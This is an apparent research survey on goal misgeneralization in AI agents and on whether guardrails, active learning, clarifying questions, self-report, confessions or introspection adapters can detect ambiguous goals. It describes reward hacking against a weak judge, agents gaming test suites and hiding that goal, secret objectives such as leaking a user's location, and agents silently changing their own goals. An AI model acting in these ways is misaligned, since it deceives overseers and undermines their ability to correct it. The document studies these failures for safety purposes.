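
Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a detector that keeps several hypotheses by design. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own. It would form theories about the world, give them probabilities, and answer questions with an explicit level of uncertainty. Used as a guardrail, it would estimate the risk of each action that an agent proposes and block the action if the risk were too high. For hypotheses h, the estimate is

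P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(h | data) × P(harm | action, h).

Suppose that, in the version of CoinRun where the wall kills the character, the guardrail gives a probability of 0.98 to "the wall is harmless" and 0.02 to "the wall is deadly". It then estimates a 2 percent risk in running to the wall, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 percent blocks the agent and one with a limit of 5 percent lets it run. A more cautious design could use the worst prediction of any hypothesis that is at least, say, a hundredth as probable as the leading one. This design would put the risk at 100 percent and block the agent, but it would also block many harmless actions, for much the same reason that a KWIK learner with a long list of hypotheses asks many questions.

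The guardrail must assign a reasonable probability to the true hypothesis or one close to it. It must also calculate probabilities accurately, and because no computer can sum over every theory of the real world, a neural network would have to approximate them. The definition of "harm" also has to cover the failure. Running past the coin in ordinary CoinRun hurts nobody, so an accurate guardrail would allow it. To catch the wrong goal, the guardrail would have to estimate whether the designers would object to the action, using hypotheses that include different goals they might have meant. It would then be a reward posterior outside the agent, where the agent's training could not reduce it to a single goal.

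The 2025 proposal sets out a design and a research plan but doesn't test a working guardrail. Friedl and colleagues say their results apply to it too. Even if a system has no goals, it can be unclear whether it reports what is true or what people would write. An exact Bayesian learner would keep both possibilities and report its uncertainty, but a network trained to approximate one might learn only the second.

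### If the detector misgeneralizes too

Any detector that learns from data similar to the agent's may fail in the same way as the agent. The detectors that relied on Alice's name did something like this. Language models from different companies also make correlated errors, which suggests that using a detector from a different developer gives little protection.

A detector only has to flag when the agent's goal may be wrong. It doesn't have to know the right goal, so its errors matter mostly when they coincide with the agent's. Suppose an agent pursues the wrong goal in 5 percent of new situations. If the detector misses 20 percent of these cases, the error goes undetected in 1 percent of new situations. If the agent and the detector share a blind spot and the detector misses 90 percent of these cases, that figure rises to 4.5 percent.

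In CoinRun, a detector's training data mattered more than its input. The image skyline, which was trained on levels with misplaced coins, succeeded, while a Deep SVDD detector that used the same images but was trained only on ordinary levels did not. A detector needed some indication of which pixels mattered, as well as access to them.

That indication could come from outside the game. A simple program could search the training record and list everything that never varied, including the coin's position, but the list would be long and mostly trivial. A person reading it would probably pick out the coin at once, because people know what coins in platform games are for. A language model trained on a great deal of text about such games might do the same, if it can detect when a task can be interpreted in more than one way.

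## Do language models notice that a task has more than one reading?

The argument that an agent with the wrong goal will fail to notice that it is wrong is weakest for models that first get broad training, called *pretraining*, because they can represent both the intended goal and its proxies before any reward favours one. The later, narrower training for a particular job is called *fine-tuning*. Image classifiers can go through both stages, as language models do.

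If a pretrained network kept its concepts of both coins and walls after being fine-tuned to play CoinRun, a misplaced coin could make it favor two different actions, and its action confidence would drop when the two possible goals conflicted. But fine-tuning could also teach the network to rely on one concept and ignore the other, and its confidence could then stay high even though it still had both concepts.

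### Letting a classifier choose what to ask about

Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested whether pretraining gives image and text classifiers a useful kind of doubt. They used *active learning*, in which the model chooses the examples that people label:

1. Fine-tune the model on a small labelled set.
2. Run it on a larger unlabelled pool and pick the examples where its highest class probability is lowest.
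3. Get labels for those examples and add them to the training set.
4. Retrain the original model on the larger set, and repeat.

For comparison, they also picked examples at random, and they ran the whole procedure on image networks without pretraining.

One task used bird photographs like those in the ensemble experiments, but here 95 percent of the training birds had a matching background instead of all of them. A random batch of 20 would contain about one mismatched bird. The pretrained model picked mismatched birds far more often than that, although nobody had told it that backgrounds mattered. All four tasks showed some gain over random choice:

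| Task | Gain in accuracy, in points | Labels that random choice needed for the same accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbird or landbird | 11 | 5 times as many |
| Species in wildlife-camera photographs | 9 | 1.8 times as many |
| Person present, where trees or buildings are a misleading clue | 2 | 1.6 times as many |
| Star rating of a product review | 1 | 1.3 times as many |

On the mismatched birds alone, the gain averaged 25 points. Without pretraining, active learning did no better than random choice and sometimes did worse.

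The signal in this experiment was the highest class probability, which is similar to the highest action probability that worked poorly for CoinRun agents. The result suggests that low confidence can pick out the cases that separate two readings of a task if the network already has suitable concepts. Tamkin and colleagues tested for such concepts by training linear classifiers to identify the bird type and background from the network's second-to-last layer. With four possible combinations, chance is 25 percent. The classifiers averaged 40.2 percent on the pretrained network and 31.1 percent on the other network. The difference supports their explanation, but 40 percent is low enough that something else may also have contributed.

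The benefit of active learning depended on what pretraining had covered. On the wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on a larger image collection did better with active learning than with randomly chosen examples, but a network pretrained on a smaller collection did not. In preliminary tests on tissue samples and satellite images, which look little like the pretraining photographs, even pretrained networks gained nothing from active learning.

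The bird task was also less ambiguous than CoinRun. Active learning helped more as mismatched birds became rarer, but they still made up 5 percent of the examples in the rarest setting, whereas no ordinary CoinRun level has a misplaced coin. Tamkin and colleagues point out that a model can't ask about examples that are missing from its pool.

### Leaving something out of the instructions

More recently, researchers have tested language-model agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. They remove some information from a task's complete instructions and see whether the agent asks for it.

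*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models as agents on 500 reports of faults in real software. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a vaguer summary, then played a user who could answer questions from the full report. When the agents were required to ask questions, all six fixed significantly more faults than they did from the summary alone. The largest improvement was 74 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the success rate it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 percent.

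The researchers then made asking optional and gave each agent either a full report or a summary. A neutral prompt mentioned that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, while a strong one told it that asking was critical to success. A model that detects missing information should ask about summaries and leave full reports alone:

| Model | Neutral prompt: asked about summaries | Neutral prompt: asked about full reports | Strong prompt: asked about summaries | Strong prompt: asked about full reports |
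| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama asked questions about as often when nothing was missing as when something was, so its questions were almost useless as a sign of ambiguity. Qwen 3 Coder fixes faults about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 when it has the full report, but it never asked questions, so skill at the task evidently doesn't lead a model to ask.

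Claude Sonnet 4 separated the two kinds of report well, but the test may have been easy. The summaries had lost most of their code snippets and error messages, while real reports that lack important information often still contain some. A model could have recognized the summaries by their style without working out what was missing.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, checked that the missing information mattered. They deleted one or two details from each instruction, ran agents on the result several times, and sorted the tasks by whether the agents always failed, sometimes failed, or reliably guessed the missing detail. They then gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. In the table, a success means that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

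| Model | Office and web tools: runs with a question | Success without and with the question tool | Code repair: runs with a question | Success without and with the question tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46%, 72% | 12% | 69%, 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

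These models are stronger than most of those in Ambig-SWE, and asking clearly helped them on the tool tasks. The answers recovered much of the performance lost to incomplete instructions, but not enough to match the 87 percent or more that all four had solved with complete instructions. On code repair, three of the four almost stopped asking, partly because the missing details were easier to guess, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very well without help. Still, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points by asking, so Gemini would probably have done better if it had asked.

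How often a model asks questions also depends on what it believes about the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions across 300 runs when the prompt described a user waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive. This is sensible, but it means that the number of questions depends on how much the model thinks asking would bother the user, as well as on how uncertain it is. GPT-5.2 may ask too readily. A language model judge found unnecessary questions in 38 percent of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked anything.

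Pu and colleagues also compared deleting a detail with replacing it by a vague phrase such as "the file". Agents given the vague phrase often made confident, wrong assumptions, while a missing detail may be easier to notice. This is discouraging for detecting goal ambiguity, because nothing is visibly missing when, for example, the coin in a CoinRun level is moved from its usual place.

### Gaps that do not stop the work

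In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished between gaps in the instructions that stop an agent from finishing a task and gaps that don't. They adapted 48 computer tasks by removing or making vague the goal, the context (such as which data source to use), or the constraints (such as which files are off limits). They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four *harnesses*, the software that feeds a model its instructions and carries out its commands. They scored the agents against the complete instructions, regardless of what the agents had been told.

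Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate what answers would have achieved, the researchers took every run in which an agent asked something and substituted that agent's average result with complete instructions:

| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
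| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The estimates also give a rough idea of how often agents asked. An answer turns a failed run into one with a 76.5 percent chance of success, so a gain of 24.1 points for missing goals implies that agents asked in about 24.1 / 76.5, or 32 percent, of those runs. For missing constraints, the same calculation gives about 4 percent. (This assumes that the runs with questions were otherwise typical.)

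An agent with no stated goal soon gets stuck, which is a strong hint that something is missing, but agents with no stated constraints finished the task as often as they did with complete instructions. It is a little unfair to penalize an agent for breaking a rule it never saw. Still, some of the tools gave access to protected information, which was a reason to ask before using them. The missing-constraint runs are the closest case in these benchmarks to the CoinRun agent, which also goes to the wrong place without anything stopping it.

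GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates when instructions were complete, but the two lowest average rates when something was missing. Crediting the models with answers to their questions did not change the order. How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents asked a question in an average of 26.6 percent of runs in the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three. Testing a model in one harness therefore may not show how it behaves in another.

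### Permission to quit

An agent can also respond to ambiguity by stopping. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 144 tasks with tools such as bank accounts, smart locks and medical records. The instructions were harmless but left out something important. A language model simulated the tools and scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

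Each model attempted every task under three prompts. The default prompt did not mention quitting. The simple prompt added that the agent could quit whenever it wanted. The detailed prompt said the agent *must* quit in certain situations, such as when it needed more information about what it should be doing. A colleague who knew nothing about the test tasks wrote the detailed prompt.

In one task, the user asked the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a saved note, but the note contained two addresses. With the default prompt, the agent sent the money to the first address. With the simple prompt, it wrote in its reasoning that the choice was ambiguous but still sent the money to the first address. With the detailed prompt, it stopped and asked which address the user meant.

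The middle case matters for any safeguard based on an agent's own doubt. The agent had noticed the ambiguity, and its action gave no sign of it. Averaged over all 12 models, the simple prompt raised safety by 0.17 points and the detailed prompt by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by 0.01 and 0.03. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Safety, default prompt | Safety, detailed prompt | Helpfulness, default prompt | Helpfulness, detailed prompt | Tasks quit, detailed prompt |
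| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

The six proprietary models gained 0.64 on average, while the open-weight models gained about 0.15 on average across six tests. GPT-5 was the safest under the default prompt and rarely quit, so it may have found safe ways to finish tasks that other models abandoned.

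Plaut, who supervised the project, acknowledges that the experiment cannot show whether permission to quit made the difference, because the detailed prompt also told agents to think about safety, which might have been enough alone. His team plans to test a safety prompt that does not mention quitting. The test also contained only underspecified tasks, chosen for their risks, so an agent that quit at random would often have been right to quit. We therefore cannot infer from the small loss of helpfulness how often these agents would abandon ordinary, clear requests.

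### When asking is the wrong lesson

Prompting is an unreliable way to get models to ask good questions. Deepseek-v2, for example, asked less when it was encouraged more strongly. Developers can instead train models to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much each type of missing information affects success on software tasks and uses the results to design the training objective. But a model can also learn the wrong lesson about asking from its training.

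Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher worked examples of sums that each had two unknowns. The examples fitted at least two rules. One was to ask for every unknown value, and another was to ask at least one question before answering. The rules agree whenever a sum has an unknown in it, and Gopher did well on sums with one or three. They disagree only when a sum has no unknowns. Given 6 + 2, Gopher asked for the value of 6. Once the user had told it that 6 was 6, it gave the correct answer of 8.

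The prompt had told Gopher to give the answer once it knew the values of all the variables, but the examples outweighed this clear instruction. Pretraining did not prevent the error either, although Gopher had read an enormous amount of text and presumably had the concept of a known number. Newer models would probably not make such a crude mistake, but some of GPT-5.2's unnecessary questions could have a similar origin. If so, a high rate of questions would reflect a learned habit rather than doubt.

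### From ambiguous instructions to ambiguous training

The agent benchmarks cover only ambiguous instructions. A model can reread its instructions, but it usually can't look up the examples and rewards that shaped its goal. The bird experiment comes closer to testing for ambiguity in a learned goal, because its labels fitted two readings. But those models were classifiers early in their training, and the researchers gave them a pool containing images that could distinguish the two readings.

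Plaut writes that he knows of no systematic study of goal misgeneralization in language models. Such a study would have to establish which situations training had covered, and that is difficult because the pretraining data are enormous and rarely public.

An agent can ask good questions about its instructions and still have learned the wrong goal. Suppose developers reward a coding agent whenever its changes pass a set of tests. If the tests are thorough throughout training, an agent that aims to fix the fault earns the same reward as one that aims only to pass the tests. Given a vague bug report, either agent would benefit from asking for the missing error message. The second agent could then write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Ambig-SWE uses tests to check each repair, so it would count the agent's question as well chosen and its fix as successful.

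## Can a model report the goal that training gave it?

A coding agent that has learned only to pass tests might reveal this if asked what it is trying to do. It might describe its behaviour, such as writing code to recognize the test inputs, or explain the process behind that behaviour. Or it might point out that fixing the fault and passing the tests earned the same reward throughout its training, so it could have learned either goal. Only the last answer would show that the agent had detected the ambiguity, because an agent could describe its behaviour perfectly without suspecting that its training also fitted another goal.

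### Describing a trained behaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that a language model fine-tuned on a narrow behaviour can often describe that behaviour without being trained to describe itself. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used three of Betley's settings with open models. The researchers trained one model to prefer risky gambles and another to write insecure code. Others learned a game in which they had to get a person to say a secret word without saying it themselves. The researchers asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The models described themselves correctly in 100 percent of answers about risk, 82 percent about code, and about 70 percent about the game.

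These results came from a *LoRA adapter*, a small trainable add-on that leaves the original network unchanged. A much smaller adapter in a single layer did nearly as well, and so did adding one fixed vector to the model's activations. One possible explanation is that a vector representing a concept such as "risk" could push a model both toward risky gambles and toward the word "risk" when someone asks about its preferences, without the model examining itself. The vectors were also specific to their subject. When the researchers applied the risk vectors to the code model, or the code vectors to the risk model, only 10 to 22 percent of answers were correct.

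Models' self-descriptions change with some changes in their behaviour. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that had become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning described themselves as more harmful. After further training to realign them, they described themselves as less harmful again. The effect was strong in models trained on trivia and weaker in those trained on code.

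However, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) discusses earlier work in which models were much worse at describing their own behaviour when it appeared only under a narrow trigger. A misgeneralized goal is similar in that it also appears only in some situations.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

A well-informed outsider might be able to give the same correct description of a model that the model gives of itself. To rule this out, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) counts a report as introspection only if a stronger model with access to the first model's training data could not make it.

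They asked models about hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character of their answer would be, and compared the prediction with the model's real answer. Untrained models did about as well as someone who always guessed the commonest answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did:

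| Model making the prediction | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

More training data did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at about 35 percent. Further training on another model's answers changed GPT-4o's own behaviour. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time, although it had seen no examples of predictions about the new behaviour.

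The advantage disappeared on questions closer to a model's dispositions. When asked whether Llama would switch its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?", Llama predicted correctly 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 percent. Models also failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Binder and colleagues suspect that the models succeed by running the hypothetical prompt internally and reading off the result, which would work only for short answers. If so, a model might predict what it would do at a misplaced coin, but someone would have to think of asking about that case, and could just as easily test the model on it.

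Later work disagrees about how far this ability goes. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports that models failed to introspect about grammar, and warns that a model may predict itself better than another model can simply because the two have different data or inductive biases. Binder's team tried to control for differences in ability by training each model in a pair to predict the other. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), by contrast, reports that frontier models had privileged access to their own policies, although the skill did not transfer easily between models or tasks.

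*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports the most sceptical results. Training models to predict themselves barely changed how accurately they reported their broader dispositions. The score rose from 0.18 to 0.19 for a Llama model and from 0.13 to 0.20 for a Qwen model. Self-reports improved on a test of discrimination, but so did predictions based only on the average behaviour of other models, because the training had made each model behave more like the rest. Any study of self-report needs to compare against such predictions, since a model that describes a typical assistant will often be right about itself.

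By Binder's definition, a model's knowledge of which of two goals it learned may be introspective, but its knowledge that training fitted both is not, because anyone with the training data could work that out. A model could therefore be good at introspection and bad at recognizing ambiguity, or the reverse.

### Detecting an injected concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published in 2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested more directly whether models can observe their internal states. Lindsey told a model that somebody might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. On some trials Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and on control trials added nothing. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent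 of injections, with almost no false alarms.

The control trials show that these models weren't just agreeing with the suggestion. Other researchers have since found that open models, including one from the Qwen family, can also detect injected concepts. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the output probabilities of open models carried information about an injection even when their written answers denied it, so a model's answers may understate what it can detect. But in one replication that *Latent Introspection* discusses, models could not reliably tell a change to their activations from a matched change to the text they were reading, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

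That would be enough to notice an injected concept but probably not a wrong goal, because a wrong goal is part of the model's normal operation. Mechanistic anomaly detectors have the same weakness.

### Training models to confess

If models can access more than they report, training might teach them to report more of it. OpenAI has tried rewarding a model separately for honesty. As Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, the model first answers a request and then writes a confession, which lists what the answer should have achieved and states whether it did. An honest admission doesn't reduce the reward for the answer.

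In one experiment, the model had to write letters whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model judging the answers was bad at counting, so the trained model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge became worse at catching bad answers as training went on, yet confessions about those answers became nearly 100 percent accurate, even though the same judge scored them. Barak and colleagues think that admitting a failure is easier than inventing a convincing lie, and that a judge can check an admission more easily than find the fault unaided.

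Their reasoning applies best to a model that knows it has done something wrong. They found that confessions fail more often when the original mistake came from genuine confusion. They also warn that a model may answer questions honestly but leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. An agent that has learned the wrong goal might be in both situations.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 examples in which it answered a factual question, sometimes falsely, and then said honestly whether the answer was true. Next, they gave the model long tasks with a secret objective, such as sharing the user's location with an outside address, and told it not to reveal the objective. When they questioned it, its answers identified which runs had a secret objective with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. (F1 combines the share of cases caught with the share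 of alarms that are correct.) Without the training, the model always denied having a secret objective and scored 0.

But the secret objective was written in the prompt, so the experiment tests whether the model will disclose an objective it knows. Li and colleagues point out that a model might learn an objective from training without being able to describe it.

### Reporting what fine-tuning changed

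In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to get models to describe objectives like these. They made hundreds of versions of one language model, each with a known planted behaviour, and trained a single adapter to make every version describe its own. They then attached the adapter to models it had not been trained on. On the 56 models in AuditBench, an investigating agent with this tool succeeded in 59 percent of runs, compared with 53 percent for the next best tool.

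They also tried the adapter on a replica of the model from the earlier auditing game, which had learned 52 habits that all served one hidden objective, earning high scores from reward models. With the adapter, the model admitted to 16 of these habits, up from 2 without it, but it never stated the objective.

Shenoy and colleagues also report that the adapter tends to produce false reports of some behaviours from its training set when a model lacks them. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the same adapter on seven planted behaviours and one control, using 100 questions with five answers each. The share of questions with at least one answer describing the behaviour ranged from zero to 100 percent. In the two worst cases, at least 99 percent of answers confidently described a different behaviour.

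Their own method trains a new adapter for each model on that model's fine-tuning data. It averaged 66 percent across the eight settings, compared with 39 percent for the shared adapter. In one setting, which is unusually close to goal ambiguity, they trained a model to give false answers to trivia questions, such as that Paris is the capital of Latvia. The examples fitted both a narrow rule about trivia and a broad rule about answering falsely in general, and the model learned something closer to the broad one. With its new adapter, the model described the general habit in 420 of 500 answers, according to an automated judge. Independent raters accepted only about 30 percent of the reports that the judge had called general, so the true figure is probably much lower.

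To check that an adapter wasn't just repeating the training data, researchers tested one model at five points while it was being fine-tuned to answer in French whenever it saw a trigger. The reports were correct for at most 8 percent of questions before the model had learned the behaviour well, and for more than half afterwards. This is good evidence that the reports depend on what a model has learned. But when a model reports that it tends to answer falsely, it is not reporting that its training would also have fitted a narrower rule.

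*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) uses 213 publicly available fine-tuned models, many of them trained for purposes unrelated to safety. This makes its data set more realistic in one respect, because developers do not plant misgeneralized goals on purpose. The researchers measured how each model had become safer or riskier than its original on 1,523 prompts, and trained adapters to report the change. The reports generalized to new models and new categories of harm. But they describe changes in behaviour, and the researchers needed a test for each kind of change before they could train an adapter to report it.

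### Reasoning about one's own goal

A capable language-model agent might recognize the ambiguity without special access to its internal states. In an argument popular on AI safety forums, the agent splits a long task into subgoals. When it finishes one, it asks what the subgoal was for, and works back to the user's request. It may then ask why it follows users' requests. No document answers this question, because the answer is implicit in the network's weights. An agent that misunderstands its goal will pursue it badly, so it has a practical reason to investigate.

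Training discourages an agent from rethinking what it was asked to do, because abandoning a task halfway earns no reward. But training also rewards the agent for interpreting requests carefully and for dropping subgoals that no longer help. Once the agent rarely abandons its task in training, there is little left to penalize, so its habit of staying on task may be only as strong as the training situations required. If the agent had a lasting memory, it would need to reconsider its goal only once for the conclusion to affect everything it did later.

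An agent could plausibly at least work out that its goal is uncertain, though this is a conjecture, and direct experiments on it were lacking in late 2025. A coding agent that knows how developers train such systems could infer that it may have learned the goal of passing tests. This inference would be as generic as the self-descriptions in *Strangers to Themselves*. The agent could still recognize the ambiguity from it, but wouldn't know which goal it had learned.

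If the agent concluded that its goal differed from the intended one, it could report this, keep the goal, or change it. It would have good reason to report it if it cared about what its designers meant, or if training had made it reliably honest. An agent that cares only about passing tests would probably keep its goal, because it would expect to pass fewer tests if it started caring about something else. (It would also have a motive to keep quiet.)

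An agent that partly aims to do what its designers want might change its goal to be closer to their intention. But it might also arrive at a goal that neither training nor its designers had favoured. For example, it might decide that being harmless requires it to stop people from taking risks. Even a good change would be hard for people to check if the agent made it without telling them. The safeguard therefore works best if the agent asks before it settles the question by itself.

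### A test with two rules

A decisive test of self-report would start with training examples that fit exactly two rules. English questions are a well-studied case. To turn "My dog will bark" into a question, a model can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules give "Will my dog bark?" For "My dog that can swim will bark", the main-clause rule gives "Will my dog that can swim bark?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Can my dog that swim will bark?"

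Researchers have measured how retrained copies behave in this case. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), 79 small language models learned from sentences on which the rules agree. On sentences that separate the rules, the models split into two groups, one following the first-auxiliary rule and the other following the main-clause rule. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports similar clusters among 80 copies trained from different random starting points. Model size also mattered. Most three-layer models were right about 70 percent of the time, while most six-layer models followed the main-clause rule perfectly and some never followed it.

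These models can't discuss what they learned, so the full test needs a conversational model and an unfamiliar pair of rules:

1. Fine-tune 100 copies on examples that fit both rules, changing only the random seed.
2. Before showing any copy an example that separates the rules, ask which rule it follows, what other rule would fit its training, and how likely a newly trained copy is to follow each.
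3. Run every copy on examples that separate the rules, and compare the answers with the results.

Suppose 70 copies follow rule A and 30 follow rule B. A copy that correctly says "I follow A" but can't name B has described its behaviour and missed the ambiguity. A copy that names both rules has recognized the ambiguity, and its forecast of the split shows whether it also knows how training tends to resolve it. The forecast can be scored by its average squared error, which is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² if it gives A a probability of p. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.21, an even guess scores 0.25, and a forecast of 0.99 scores 0.29, so a copy that follows A and assumes the others do too does worse than one that guesses evenly. With 100 copies the measured split is accurate only to within about 9 points, so the experiment should cover many pairs of rules with different splits.

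The experiment needs two controls. First, some copies should be trained on examples that rule out B. If these copies still name more than one rule, the models may have learned to claim ambiguity whatever their data. Second, the researchers should show the training examples to the original model and ask it which rules fit. If it does as well as the fine-tuned copies, their self-reports are no more informative than having a language model read the training examples.

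A model can make a correct forecast without detecting the ambiguity. If all 100 copies learned A, the correct forecast would be 100 percent, and a copy that had never considered B would get it right. The training examples would still fit both rules, and the designers might have meant B. Agents trained on ordinary CoinRun levels may be an example, since they all seem to run to the right. In such cases, only the question about the other rule tests whether a model has detected the ambiguity.

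It is unclear whether anyone has run the whole test. The studies of English questions measured how copies divide but not what they report. The self-report experiments asked models what they do or what they are hiding, but not what other goal would have fit their training.

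## Which tests measure detection of ambiguity in a trained goal?

Researchers have built many environments in which training fits more than one goal. Most of their experiments record which goal an agent learns, and few record whether the agent or anything else noticed that there was an alternative. A test of detection needs four parts:

1. training situations in which two or more goals earn the same reward;
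2. test situations in which those goals call for different actions;
3. an intended goal that the testers fix beforehand;
4. a detector that they score on both kinds of situation, because an alarm that always goes off catches every ambiguity.

The CoinRun experiments on asking for help lacked only the last part, because they scored agents on levels with relocated coins but not on ordinary levels.

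### Mazes, keys and chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes three environments besides CoinRun:

| Environment | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | One yellow line, anywhere | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem |
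| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

As in CoinRun, the goal in the cheese maze could be either an object or a place. The researchers also let the cheese appear at random within a region around the corner. As they enlarged the region, the agents found cheese elsewhere more often, but still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. A tester could vary the region's size to make the ambiguity easier or harder to spot.

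In the maze with the line, the agent chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, not counting trials in which the line blocked its way. Nothing in training makes this choice wrong, because "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" fit the training equally well. The testers have to declare one of them the intended goal, and an agent that wants to do what they meant can find out which only by asking. This makes the maze a purer test of ambiguity than CoinRun, where most people would guess that the coin matters.

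Keys and chests is a different kind of problem. The agent needs a key to open a chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training data therefore show that keys are worth nothing in themselves, and a learner with a reward posterior could be almost certain that the goal is to open chests. But when chests are plentiful, collecting every key is also the best way to open as many as possible, so two habits earn about the same. A detector that looked for a second reward function might correctly find none while the agent went on collecting useless keys. To catch this failure, a detector would have to look at what the policy does. (The agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen, a goal that nobody would have put on a list.)

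In all three environments, as in CoinRun, pursuing the wrong goal costs the agent only time and reward.

### Goals that the testers did not list

"Yellow things" is a poor description of what agents learn in the maze with the line. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that the original game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems about 20 percent of the time. They redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, so that an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent then took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

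The researchers measured capability separately from preference. A trained agent reached an object in 4 steps on average and a random one in 96, so a long episode was a sign of incompetence. They measured preference by counting which object each agent reached first over 1,000 levels. To account for accidental pickups, they used a baseline in which an agent heading for a yellow line ran over an invisible object about 20 percent of the time. They therefore treated choosing an object 80 percent of the time as a full preference for it. Without such a baseline, researchers could mistake accidental pickups for pursuit of the intended goal.

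Most of the first 100 agents, which differed only in their random seeds, preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers made the line green, many agents preferred the line. Digital images represent yellow as a mixture of red and green, which reach the network as separate channels, and the agents had apparently learned to find the object through one channel or the other. With black backgrounds, agents divided about evenly between a red line and a green one. A detector that tested for ambiguity between colour and shape would have been right to flag the goal as ambiguous, but it would have identified the wrong alternatives.

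Some goals are also rare. Of 512 agents that trained on a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A tester who trained 10 agents would have had about a 2 percent chance of seeing a behaviour this rare. Testers should train many copies and include test objects chosen without a particular pair of goals in mind.

### Varying how rare the evidence is

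The environments above have no training levels that separate the goals, except where the researchers moved the cheese or coin on purpose. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* varies the share of such levels in three small gridworlds: one with cheese that is usually in a corner, one with cheese that is usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. A level separates the goals if some policy that is best for the proxy is not best for the intended goal. The researchers set the share at 0 percent, at values from 0.001 to 10 percent, and at 100 percent, and tested every agent on separating levels.

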